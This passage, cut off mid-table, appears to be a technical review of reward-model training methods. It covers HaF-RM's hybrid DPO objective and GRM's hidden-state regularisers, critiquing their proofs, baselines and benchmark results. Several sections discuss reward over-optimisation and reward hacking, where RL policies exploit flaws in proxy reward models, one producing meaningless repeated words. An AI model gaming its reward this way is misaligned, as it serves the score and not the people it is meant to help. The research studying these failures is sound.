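Liu and colleagues' description of the policy loss as token-level supervision is only partly right, because the DPO loss depends on the total log-probability of each response. In the example, its gradient raises the log-probability of every token in the chosen response with the same weight, $0.2 \times 0.1 \times (1 - \sigma(0.6)) = 0.007$, whether the token belongs to a correct date or a clumsy phrase. It lowers the log-probability of every token in the rejected response with the same weight. If the two responses start with the same words, the effects on those words cancel. The policy loss uses the same labels as the Bradley-Terry loss, so it adds no information about which tokens led to the preference.

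Adding the DPO loss changes where the gradient from the preference label enters the network. The Bradley-Terry gradient enters at the last hidden state and reaches earlier positions only through the attention layers. The DPO gradient enters directly at the hidden state before each token, because the language-model head predicts the token from that state. Its weight of 0.007 is small next to the 0.31 on each reward score, but it applies at every position.

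The project's web page, *HaF-RM*, gives a second reason for the policy loss. A reward model starts from a language model whose preferences are already nearly aligned, but the reward head has to learn its mapping from scratch. The gradient at the last hidden state is proportional to the reward head's weights $w$, so while these are close to random, training pushes the hidden states in a fairly arbitrary direction. The language-model head is already trained, so its gradients should be useful from the first step. If this is right, the policy loss helps mostly early in training, and a plain reward model might catch up later.

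### What the theory proves

Liu and colleagues also give two theoretical results. They assume that there are ideal hidden states from which one ideal head reads off the true reward and another the best policy. Write $R$ for a model's average error in the reward and $P$ for its average error in the policy, both on the training data. The subscript $H$ stands for hybrid training and $s$ for standard training. A standard reward model has no language-model head, so $P_s$ is the error after fitting the best possible one to its hidden states. Their first proposition is that, for $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 2,

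$$P_H \le P_s - \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha} \quad\text{for some } \varepsilon > 0.$$

If we ignore $\varepsilon$, the proof combines two inequalities. Hybrid training minimises $R + \alpha P$, so $R_H + \alpha P_H \le R_s + \alpha P_s$. Standard training minimises $R$ alone, so $R_s \le R_H$. Together they give $P_H \le P_s$.

This bounds the policy's error, but the policy isn't used for scoring. The proof's second step is that standard training fits the reward at least as well as hybrid training does, so the proof implies that hybrid training fits the reward no better. Suppose standard training reaches $R_s = 0.50$ and $P_s = 0.66$, and hybrid training reaches $R_H = 0.51$ and $P_H = 0.55$. These numbers satisfy both steps, and the hybrid model is the worse reward model. The same argument would prove that adding a loss for any other task, such as predicting the prompt's length, makes a reward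 model better at that task.

The proof doesn't derive the gap $\varepsilon$ either. Liu and colleagues reason that some gap must exist because both losses influence the result, so the hybrid model's hidden states differ from the standard model's.

The second proposition is about the hidden states, which do matter for the reward. Let $e_H$ and $e_s$ be their average distances from the ideal ones. The derivation arrives at

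$$g_{\min}\,(e_H - e_s) \le (g_{\max} - g_{\min})\,e_s + 2\delta - \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha k}.$$

Here $g_{\min}$ and $g_{\max}$ limit how strongly the ideal language-model head responds to a change in the hidden state, $\delta$ allows for the difference between the trained head and the ideal one, and $k$ converts differences in output into policy error. (The main text of the preprint places the constants slightly differently from the derivation in its appendix.)

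The proposition guarantees that hybrid training brings the hidden states closer to the ideal only if the right-hand side is negative. Liu and colleagues don't measure any of the constants. In the example above, $\varepsilon/\alpha$ is 0.11. If $g_{\min} = 1$, $g_{\max} = 2$, $e_s = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $k = 1$, the right-hand side is 0.29, so the hybrid model's hidden states could be almost twice as far from the ideal as the standard model's. Liu and colleagues suggest that tuning $\alpha$ can make the right-hand side negative. But errors can't be negative, so $\varepsilon/\alpha$ can't exceed $P_s$, and there may be no $\alpha$ that works.

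The proposition also assumes that the ideal hidden states are unique. In a neural network they aren't, because rotating all the hidden states and rotating the weights of both heads to match leaves the outputs unchanged.

A better argument for the hybrid objective would be that it may rank unseen pairs better despite fitting the training pairs slightly worse, because preference labels are noisy. Liu and colleagues compare the policy loss to a regularisation loss, but neither proposition covers generalisation. In the preprint's abstract, they cite theoretical justifications alongside the experiments. In the abstract published in July 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, they cite only the experiments.

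### Accuracy on the training distribution

They trained all 2.7 billion parameters of Phi-2 and used LoRA to train Mistral-7B-Instruct. For each of five datasets, they trained a standard reward model, a hybrid one and a DPO model scored by its implicit reward. The datasets were the helpful and harmless parts of Anthropic HH, Chatbot Arena, the safety dataset BeaverTails, and human preferences from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback. The datasets range in size from 8,722 pairs for AlpacaFarm to 47,625 for BeaverTails. The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent on held-out pairs from the dataset each model was trained on.

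| Model | Training | Helpful | Harmless | Chatbot Arena | BeaverTails | AlpacaFarm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Standard | 64.3 | 69.5 | 79.3 | 76.0 | 58.4 | 69.5 |
| Phi-2 | DPO | 69.7 | 66.3 | 66.8 | 87.8 | 52.6 | 68.6 |
| Phi-2 | Hybrid | 76.4 | 70.4 | 79.0 | 84.0 | 60.8 | 74.1 |
| Mistral | Standard | 76.2 | 72.7 | 79.8 | 80.8 | 56.3 | 73.2 |
| Mistral | DPO | 74.3 | 70.3 | 81.9 | 92.7 | 60.3 | 75.9 |
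| Mistral | Hybrid | 75.8 | 73.1 | 81.9 | 88.7 | 63.1 | 76.5 |

The hybrid model has the best average for both language models, ahead of the standard model by 4.6 and 3.4 points. It is never more than 0.4 points below the standard model. On Mistral, its lead over DPO is only 0.6 points.

The improvement over standard training varies widely across datasets. On Phi-2, the helpful data and BeaverTails account for 20 of the 23 points gained across the five datasets. On Mistral, BeaverTails and AlpacaFarm account for nearly 15 of 17. Elsewhere the two methods are close, and some of the differences are within sampling error. If the 8,722 AlpacaFarm pairs are what remained after Liu and colleagues set aside 10% for testing, the test set has about 970 pairs, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 2.4-point gain on Phi-2 could then easily be due to chance, though the 6.8-point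 gain on Mistral is harder to attribute to it.

DPO is the most accurate method on BeaverTails with both language models. The hybrid model comes second, with accuracy about two thirds of the way from the standard model's to DPO's in both cases. One possible reason is that safe responses, especially refusals, tend to use similar words, and a reward computed from token probabilities easily captures wording.

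Liu and colleagues also trained the three models on two mixtures, one combining the two parts of Anthropic HH and the other sampled evenly from all five datasets. The hybrid model was again the most accurate with both.

### Were the standard models fully trained?

Some of the standard models seem to have learned surprisingly little from their own training data. Liu and colleagues also tested every model on the four datasets it wasn't trained on. On the helpful data, the standard Phi-2 model trained on that data scored 64.3%, while the one trained on Chatbot Arena scored 67.9%. On BeaverTails, the standard Phi-2 model trained on BeaverTails scored 76.0%, barely more than the 75.4% of a model trained on about 13,000 pairs from the harmless data. On AlpacaFarm, the standard Mistral model trained on AlpacaFarm scored 56.3%, while models trained on Chatbot Arena and the helpful data scored 61.0%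 and 61.9%.

These are three of the four cases where the hybrid model gained the most. If we leave out the helpful data and BeaverTails, its average advantage on Phi-2 falls from 4.6 points to 1.0.

Liu and colleagues noticed part of this pattern and suggest that AlpacaFarm may be too small to train a reward model completely. That can't explain the result on BeaverTails, the largest of the five datasets. Every run had 3,200 training steps with a batch size of 16. If a batch holds 16 pairs, that is about one pass through BeaverTails, nearly four through the helpful data and almost six through AlpacaFarm. The standard models therefore had plenty of opportunity to learn from the smaller datasets, so the optimisation settings are a more likely explanation than the amount of data.

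The learning rate may have contributed to the hybrid method's 3.4-point gain on Mistral. Liu and colleagues trained the standard Mistral models at $1 \times 10^{-5}$ and the hybrid ones at $3 \times 10^{-5}$. LoRA often needs a higher learning rate than full training, so the lower setting may have held the standard models back. Without a standard model trained at $3 \times 10^{-5}$, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the policy loss. The Phi-2 comparison is cleaner because both methods used $1 \times 10^{-5}$, though that rate could still suit one loss better than the other.

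Their tests with different values of $\alpha$ also suggest that the policy loss speeds up training. Training was slow with the reward loss alone, but adding the policy loss at a weight of just 0.1 let the model reach the same loss in a fraction of the time. The model also began to overfit sooner, so Liu and colleagues recommend early stopping. Faster learning helps when compute is limited, but it doesn't show that the hybrid model ends up better than a standard model trained for longer or with a better learning rate.

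A negative $\alpha$, which trains the language-model head to prefer the rejected responses, made the reward model worse. This is some evidence that the policy loss helps because it favors the chosen responses, and not merely because it adds a second training objective. The main experiments have no control with an ordinary next-token loss on the chosen responses, so it is unclear whether the second loss has to involve preferences.

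The paper describes the final version of each model as the checkpoint with the highest reward on the validation set, which adds some uncertainty. The overall level of a reward is arbitrary, so taken literally, this rule would favour the checkpoint with the most inflated scores. "Highest reward" may instead mean the highest accuracy or the largest gap between the rewards of chosen and rejected responses.

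All the runs used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much the accuracies would vary between repeated runs. The limit of 512 tokens per sequence matters less for most of these datasets, whose examples average 60 to 90 tokens for the prompt and response together. In Chatbot Arena the average is 258, and some examples probably lost their endings. The experiments also contain few long responses, which is a weakness because the case for supervising every position is strongest when the training signal from the label has to propagate back through hundreds of tokens.

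### Testing on other datasets

The averages over all four datasets are hard to interpret when a model is tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, because the datasets reflect different preferences. A Phi-2 model trained on the harmless data ranks only 29.4% of Chatbot Arena pairs correctly with the hybrid loss and 28.9% with the standard loss. It has presumably learned to prefer cautious answers, while Chatbot Arena users tend to prefer helpful ones.

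Liu and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on only the related datasets. They group AlpacaFarm, Chatbot Arena and the helpful data as measures of overall quality, and BeaverTails and the harmless data as measures of safety. The figures below for standard training and DPO are derived from the differences they list.

| Training data | Phi-2, standard | Phi-2, DPO | Phi-2, hybrid | Mistral, standard | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, hybrid |
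|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 66.3 | 43.8 | 67.5 | 63.8 | 59.5 | 72.2 |
| Chatbot Arena | 63.8 | 50.9 | 62.5 | 64.0 | 53.7 | 63.3 |
| Helpful | 65.2 | 46.3 | 66.1 | 67.6 | 53.2 | 67.4 |
| BeaverTails | 65.0 | 66.0 | 70.6 | 70.5 | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| Harmless | 75.4 | 68.3 | 76.9 | 74.3 | 71.0 | 76.7 |
| Average | 67.1 | 55.1 | 68.7 | 68.0 | 61.2 | 70.3 |

The hybrid model leads the standard one by an average of 1.6 points on Phi-2 and 2.3 points on Mistral, about a third and two thirds of its respective advantages on familiar data. The largest gain by far is 8.4 points, for Mistral trained on AlpacaFarm, while the other four gains on Mistral average 0.7 points. The standard Mistral model trained on AlpacaFarm had also done badly on AlpacaFarm's own test set. Over all four unfamiliar datasets, including the unrelated ones, the hybrid model's advantage is 0.3 points on Phi-2 and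 1.2 on Mistral.

On Mistral, hybrid training on the helpful data lowered accuracy on BeaverTails from 45.3% to 36.0%, and hybrid training on Chatbot Arena lowered it from 45.1% to 38.5%. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that the standard model learned the training preferences less thoroughly and so kept more ability to judge by other criteria, but they leave testing this to future work. If they are right, part of what makes the hybrid model succeed on familiar data also makes it worse at judging other kinds of preference, which matters to a developer who wants one reward model for both helpfulness and safety.

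DPO's results are much worse. In Liu and colleagues' table, 22 of DPO's 40 scores on unfamiliar datasets lie within five points of 50%, and the rest range from 31.8% to 71.0%. This spread doesn't support their description of nearly all the results as converging to about 50%. On Chatbot Arena, the Phi-2 models trained with DPO scored between 31.8% and 39.3%, well below chance. A score that far below 50% means that the model can still tell responses apart but systematically ranks the wrong one higher, perhaps because of length or style.

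DPO also does much worse here than in the experiments by Lin and colleagues. It trails standard training by 12 points on Phi-2 and 7 on Mistral, while in their experiments implicit rewards trailed explicit ones by 2.8 points on unfamiliar datasets. Lin and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each method, so DPO may be a rather weak baseline here.

### Picking responses

To test best-of-n, Liu and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt from Phi-2 and eight from Mistral. A reward model built on the same language model picked one, and they checked whether GPT-3.5-turbo ranked that response first or among the top two. The percentages are averages over the five datasets, and results for random picking are included alongside them.

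| Language model | GPT's rank for the pick | Random | Standard | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, 4 responses | First | 25.0 | 26.7 | 33.8 |
| Phi-2, 4 responses | Top two | 50.0 | 49.5 | 58.3 |
| Mistral, 8 responses | First | 12.5 | 11.6 | 13.3 |
| Mistral, 8 responses | Top two | 25.0 | 23.5 | 25.3 |

The standard reward models are no better than random picking. The hybrid model is clearly better than random on Phi-2, but on Mistral its lead is less than one percentage point. The hybrid Mistral model looks a little better without the two safety datasets, whose reward models mostly learn to reject harmful text that neither language model tends to write. It then picks GPT's top choice 15.7% of the time, compared with 13.9% for the standard model. This difference comes mainly from AlpacaFarm, where the hybrid model scores 17.4% and the standard model 11.0%. On Chatbot Arena, the standard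 model does better, scoring 18.0% compared with 16.0% for the hybrid.

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4-turbo compare the two reward models' picks directly, and the hybrid model's picks again did better, especially on Phi-2.

A Mistral reward model that ranks 76.5% of held-out pairs correctly is barely better than chance at choosing among eight responses from one policy. The held-out pairs often differ in obvious ways, whereas the eight responses may be nearly equally good. GPT-3.5-turbo is also a fairly weak judge, and its rankings of such closely matched responses are noisy, which pulls every method towards the random score.

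### Training a policy

For each of three datasets, Liu and colleagues then used PPO to train one Mistral policy with a standard reward model and another with a hybrid one. They left out Phi-2 because its training was unstable. They limited responses to 128 tokens and training to 20,000 episodes, then used GPT-3.5-turbo to compare the responses from each pair of trained policies.

| Dataset | Hybrid wins | Standard wins | Hybrid win rate |
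|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 285 | 215 | 57.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 346 | 154 | 69.2% |
| Helpful | 243 | 256 | 48.7% |

With 500 comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the first two results are too far from 50% to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts given to GPT-3.5-turbo. The third is a tie. But each row compares just two training runs, and PPO can produce quite different policies when only the seed changes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is simple and that reinforcement learning is unstable at this scale.

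The big win on Chatbot Arena is puzzling because the hybrid model was worse at best-of-n on that dataset. Both results could be right, since PPO depends on the gaps between rewards and best-of-n depends only on their order. A hybrid model that spread its scores more widely over the policy's responses could speed up PPO training without ranking the responses better. Liu and colleagues don't report the reward variance, so this is only a guess.

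### Could the policy loss bring DPO's weakness with it?

Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards rely more on superficial token-level cues than explicit rewards do. Because the hybrid objective uses the DPO loss to train the layers that the reward head depends on, it could make the hidden states more sensitive to exact wording, which would make the reward head somewhat more sensitive to it too.

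There are reasons to expect the effect to be mild. Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to scoring a response by its token probabilities, which the hybrid model doesn't do. Its reward head uses the last hidden state, and the DPO loss doesn't train that state directly because there is no further token to predict. The loss can affect it only through the shared weights and the earlier positions.

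The DPO loss is a concern because it has to distinguish the chosen tokens from other tokens that would have done just as well. In the example from the previous section, training on "Yes" lowered the implicit reward of "Sure". If the shared layers are fixed, that happens entirely in the language-model head. If they can change too, training may also move the hidden states to favour "Yes" over "Sure", and the hybrid loss does not ensure that the two answers still end up with similar final hidden states.

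Adding the policy loss moved the hybrid model's accuracy on BeaverTails most of the way towards DPO's. The model probably learned more than the wording of BeaverTails, because the improvement carried over to other safety data. On the harmless part of Anthropic HH, the hybrid models trained on BeaverTails were more accurate than both alternatives. They reached 70.6% on Phi-2, compared with 65.0% for standard training and 66.0% for DPO, and 71.9% on Mistral, compared with 70.5% and 68.9%.

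Changing the dataset changes the subject, style and raters at once, so it can't isolate the effect of wording. A direct test would train standard and hybrid models on the same pairs and compare them on paraphrases and translations of the held-out responses, as Razin and colleagues did for explicit and implicit rewards. It would also have to vary $\alpha$, because a weight of 0.2 might be harmless even if a weight of 2 isn't. No such experiment appears to have been published as of late 2026.

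There also seems to be no independent replication of the original results. The most similar methods add different terms to the loss. The developers of GRM, a family of reward models that keep the language-model head to protect the hidden states, tried a DPO loss as one of several regularisers. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) explores jointly training a reward model and a text generator with shared layers, but its extra loss on the reward model constrains scores within a response.

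*Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) combines a reward loss with a language loss in a model that judges edited images, and tests several weights for the language loss.

| Benchmark | Weight 0 | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.7 | Weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditReward-Bench | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.843 | 0.851 | 0.847 |
| MMRB2 | 0.652 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.709 |

Every non-zero weight beats the reward loss alone on both benchmarks, and the best weights are much larger than the 0.2 that Liu and colleagues chose. This supports the idea that a second loss on the language-model head can improve a reward model. However, the language loss in *Joint Reward Modeling* is meant to build step-by-step reasoning into the reward model, so the improvement may come from the information in the reasoning text. The policy loss in *HAF-RM*, by contrast, uses only the original preference labels.

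## Adding a text-generation loss to protect the hidden states

Liu and colleagues added a DPO loss so that the shared layers would learn more about preferences. A loss on the language-model head could also help by keeping preference training from damaging what those layers learned in pretraining. Razin and colleagues showed that an explicit reward model scores an unfamiliar response by how the response's hidden state compares with those of the training responses. The model therefore needs hidden states that still capture meaning far from the training data. Pretraining on a huge range of text produces such hidden states, but fine-tuning on a much narrower set of preference pairs can damage them.

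### How a new head distorts old features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied this problem in image classifiers. They compared two ways of adapting a pretrained network to a new task. Full fine-tuning trains a new head and all the layers below it, while linear probing freezes those layers and trains only the head.

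A linear example, similar to one of theirs but with numbers added, shows what can go wrong. Suppose an input has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the right output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. The pretrained network computes the ideal feature, $x_1 + x_2$, so it only needs a head with weight 2. In all the training data, $x_2$ is 0. Linear probing finds the weight 2, which makes the model right for every input, including those with a non-zero $x_2$.

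Full fine-tuning starts with the head at 0 and changes the head and the feature at the same time. The gradient for the feature's weight on $x_2$ is proportional to $x_2$, which is always 0 in training, so this weight stays at 1. The weight on $x_1$ grows to 1.60 and the head grows to 1.25, where training stops because $1.25 \times 1.60 = 2$. The model now computes $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$, which fits the training data perfectly but is far too low when $x_2$ is large. If the head had started at 2, there would have been no error to correct and the feature would not have changed.

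Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are good and the test data contain directions missing from the training data, the test error never falls below a certain minimum during fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't avoid it. The minimum depends on how far the head's starting weights are from the ideal ones, and random weights are usually far away.

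Their experiments used ten test sets that differed from the training images, such as photographs of objects the network had trained on as sketches. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten unfamiliar sets. The two exceptions were built to resemble the training data closely. Training the head before unfreezing the other layers gave the best average in both columns, as expected from the theory.

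Kumar and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features for a set of animal pictures. The average was 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. The features of familiar images moved more, as predicted, but the difference is much smaller than in the linear example, where the feature doesn't change at all in the unfamiliar direction. Training the head first reduced both movements almost twentyfold.

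A standard reward model also has a randomly initialised head on top of pretrained layers. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tested whether it has the same problem. They trained Gemma 2B reward models on 8,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, training all the layers gave 66.1% accuracy and training only the head gave 62.2%. On HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the fully trained model scored 65.1% and the head-only model 68.8%. The two were level on human judgements of answers to MT-Bench questions. With 40,000 pairs or more, the fully trained model did better on all three tests. Distortion may still do some harm at that scale, but adapting the layers to the task helps more.

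### GRM and its three regularisers

Yang and colleagues' remedy is GRM, the Generalizable Reward Model. It keeps the language-model head beside the new reward head and trains both on the same hidden states with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GRM}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss. The regulariser $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}$ should keep the hidden states useful for generating text. Its weight $\alpha$ is 0.01 by default, so relative to the reward loss it counts about a twentieth as much as the policy loss in *HAF-RM*. The default reward head has a hidden layer of 1,024 units. Yang and colleagues also tested a linear head, which worked better with an $\alpha$ of 0.001.

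They tried three regularisers. One is the ordinary DPO loss, with the original language model as the reference. Another drops the reference model to save memory:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{no-ref}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The simplest uses only the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{likelihood}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_w \mid x)\big).$$

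With $\beta = 0.1$, the sigmoid likelihood loss is nearly equal to the usual next-token loss multiplied by 0.1 for responses of ordinary length. For example, if the chosen response has a log-probability of −100, the loss is $-\log\sigma(-10)$, which is almost exactly 10. This is consistent with an additional experiment in which Yang and colleagues used the next-token loss itself. It worked best with a weight of 0.001, a tenth of the default, and the results were about as good as with the sigmoid.

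The likelihood loss ignores the rejected response. The preference label only determines which of the two responses the language-model head learns to write.

### From an adversarial policy to a text loss

Yang and colleagues derive their regularisers from a game between the reward model and a policy that tries to exploit it:

$$\min_{\theta}\Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(\theta) + \gamma \max_{\pi} J(\theta, \pi)\Big\}.$$

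Here $\theta$ denotes the reward model's weights, and $J$ is the policy's average reward minus the KL penalty. A policy scores highly by finding responses that the reward model overrates, so the added term penalises a reward model under which the best possible policy could score highly.

The derivation of DPO already solves the inner problem. For each prompt, the maximum is $\beta\log Z(x)$, which equals $r(x,y) - \beta\log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ for any response $y$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for the reward $r$. Since this holds for every response, we can average it over the chosen responses $y_w$. The overall level of the rewards is arbitrary, so we can set the average reward of the chosen responses to zero. This leaves $-\beta$ times the average of $\log\pi^*(y_w \mid x)$, plus a constant. Making the chosen responses likely under $\pi^*$, as the likelihood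 term does, therefore limits what the adversary can gain.

The DPO term comes from splitting the Bradley-Terry loss into two parts and rewriting one of them in terms of $\pi^*$. The rewriting changes only the notation, because the DPO loss of $\pi^*$ equals the Bradley-Terry loss of $r$, so at this stage only the likelihood term adds anything to ordinary reward modelling. Yang and colleagues suggest that the different origins of the two terms may explain why the likelihood term works better in their experiments.

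GRM then departs from the derivation, because calculating $\pi^*$ would require $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible responses. Yang and colleagues instead use the policy defined by the language-model head, which shares its hidden states with the reward head but doesn't have to be optimal for the reward. The language-model head could learn to write the chosen responses perfectly while the reward head still gave a very high score to nonsense. The adversarial argument therefore motivates the losses, but it doesn't guarantee that GRM is harder to exploit.

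Yang and colleagues also tested a version closer to the derivation, which drops the language-model head and adds the term $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w))$ to reward high scores for chosen responses. This version raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 73.4% to 75.0% with 400,000 training pairs but made no real difference with 40,000. This is a weak test of the adversarial idea, because the model can reduce the new term by raising every score by the same amount.

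### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

The reward models in the main experiments are based on Gemma 2B and were trained for two epochs with LoRA, on either 400,000 or 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent. The ensemble averages the scores of three separately trained reward models. In the last row, the text loss uses ordinary web pages, papers and books instead of the chosen responses.

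| Method | Unified-Feedback, 400K | HHH-Alignment, 400K | MT-Bench, 400K | Unified-Feedback, 40K | HHH-Alignment, 40K | MT-Bench, 40K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the head trained | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Standard | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Margin | 72.0 | 75.0 | 72.6 | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| Label smoothing | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
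| Ensemble | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| GRM, DPO | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| GRM, DPO without reference | 73.9 | 79.7 | 73.0 | 71.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
| GRM, likelihood | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| GRM, general text | 73.0 | 79.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 74.5 | 72.9 |

With 400,000 training pairs, the likelihood version of GRM beats the standard model by 1.1 points on familiar data, 2.2 on MT-Bench and 6.4 on HHH-Alignment. We would expect larger gains on unfamiliar data if the regulariser protects features that aren't needed to rank the training pairs. The ensemble also improves on the standard model in every column, but it takes three times as much compute to train and run, and it scores clearly below GRM on HHH-Alignment.

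The largest numbers, which are on HHH-Alignment, are also the least certain. It has only about 220 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of nearly three points, compared with about half a point on the 8,000 held-out pairs of Unified-Feedback.

The label-smoothing baseline may be unfairly weak. In the loss that Yang and colleagues print for it, both terms contain the same score difference, so the formula only multiplies the standard loss by 0.8. This could be a misprint, but if they ran the formula as printed, the baseline had no label smoothing.

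### Does the second loss need preferences?

With 400,000 pairs, the three regularisers perform about equally well. With 40,000, the likelihood loss reaches 78.7% on HHH-Alignment and the DPO loss only 71.6%, little more than the standard model. The likelihood loss also leads on the other two tests, by 1.3 and 1.7 points. The DPO loss, which compares the two responses, therefore had no advantage over the likelihood loss, which only trains the model to imitate the chosen one.

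The general text contains no preferences, yet with 400,000 pairs it worked as well as the preference data. With 40,000 pairs, it raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment by 4.2 points, half the 8.4-point gain from the chosen responses. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from preserving the hidden states, and relatively little from teaching the language-model head which response people preferred. The chosen responses may also have an advantage over web pages because they resemble the text that the reward model will score. Training on the rejected responses as well would test this, but Yang and colleagues report no such experiment.

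This suggests that hybrid objectives with a DPO loss, including *HAF-RM*, may benefit more from continuing to train the language-model head than from preference supervision at each token.

The DPO and likelihood losses differ in strength at the same $\alpha$. At the start of training, the gradient on the chosen response's log-probability is half as large with DPO as with the likelihood loss. It then shrinks as the policy learns to tell the responses apart, while the likelihood gradient hardly shrinks. Tuning $\alpha$ separately for each loss could remove some of the difference at 40,000 pairs. DPO can also lower the probability of both responses, which seems at odds with preserving the model's ability to write them.

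Yang and colleagues also didn't measure how far the hidden states moved, although Kumar and colleagues did so for images. A model can keep its text loss low by changing the hidden states and the language-model head together, so good text generation doesn't prove that the original features remain. Yang and colleagues also left out the simplest remedy, training the reward head by itself before unfreezing the other layers. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the problem comes from the randomly initialized head.

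### RewardBench

With 400,000 training pairs, GRM with a linear head and the likelihood loss scored about three points higher on RewardBench than the standard model, with 71.5% against 68.2% for Gemma 2B and 79.5% against 76.3% for Mistral 7B. With 40,000 pairs, the gap was five points for Gemma (69.5% against 64.5%) and ten for Mistral (78.3% against 68.2%). Using a tenth of the data lowered GRM's score on Mistral by about one point and the standard model's by eight. The version of GRM with the same head and DPO without a reference model scored slightly lower on Mistral, at 78.3% with 400,000 pairs and 77.8% with 40,000.

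About six of the ten points Mistral gained with 40,000 pairs come from the Reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. Other training methods also changed accuracy in this category a lot. It reached 79.7% with label smoothing but was 43.6%, below chance, with margins. These swings are easier to explain by a superficial cue, such as the answer format that Wu and colleagues noticed, than by differences in reasoning ability.

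Yang and colleagues also trained all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 700,000 pairs. It scored 87.0%, compared with 84.7% for FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, which another team had trained from the same base model on the same data. GRM did better on everything except easy chat, and its largest gain was again on Reasoning (92.3% against 86.4%). Other differences between the two teams' set-ups may have contributed to the gap.

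### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

A reward model that generalises better should also delay over-optimisation. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on all of Unified-Feedback and used it as the gold model. They trained proxy reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by the gold model, then used each proxy to pick the best of up to 405 Gemma 2B responses to each of 1,000 new prompts.

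With proxies based on Mistral 7B, GRM's picks reached an average gold reward about 1.5 above the starting point, compared with 0.5 for the standard reward model's. GRM's gold reward was still rising at the end, whereas the standard model's stopped rising, or even fell, at a KL divergence of about 4, which corresponds to picking from roughly 150 responses.

The difference was bigger with PPO. The gold reward of policies trained with the baseline reward models began to fall early, while their proxy reward kept rising. With GRM, both rose. The listed KL penalty was zero, so nothing in the objective kept the policies close to their starting point. This makes the test harsher than usual practice, and the baselines might have done better with a penalty. One policy, trained on the lowest score from an ensemble of three reward models, answered a question about flying a kite by repeating meaningless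 words.

GPT-4o also compared the trained policies on 100 prompts. The policy trained with GRM won 68 comparisons and lost 27 when the reward models were based on Gemma, and won 73 and lost 21 when they were based on Mistral. These results are useful support because they don't depend on the gold model, though each comes from a single pair of training runs.

They also swapped the labels of a random 25% of the training pairs. Most baselines then over-optimised more severely, but GRM's gold reward still peaked above 1.0 and didn't fall much afterwards. But preserving the hidden states won't keep the reward head from learning a mistake that many raters share.

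Unlike real users, the gold model is a fitted reward model, trained on the same dataset as the proxies and built from the same family of language models as the 7B proxies. A flaw common to the gold model and the proxies would therefore go unnoticed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their label noise is synthetic and that they tested no model above 10 billion parameters.

### Other groups' results with GRM

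*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* includes GRM as a baseline on Gemma 2 2B, a newer model than Yang and colleagues used. The likelihood version raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 84.2% to 85.5% with 40,000 pairs and from 86.4% to 88.2% with 400,000. Both gains are within sampling error. The DPO version reached 85.3% with 40,000 pairs, so the large gap between the two regularisers disappeared. A stronger language model may benefit less from the regulariser.

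The same study tested the original Gemma 2B on RM-Bench, which separates content from style. GRM's overall accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 57.3% for the standard model. GRM was slightly more accurate when the correct response had the more elaborate style (78.6% against 76.4%) and slightly less accurate when the incorrect one did (32.0% against 33.6%). Protecting the hidden states evidently doesn't stop the reward head from using style. Pretrained hidden states contain information about a text's formatting as well as its meaning, and the preference data determine which of these the reward head learns to use.

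In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) added the likelihood loss to reward models based on two versions of Llama, and the effect differed between the two.

| Model | Training | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
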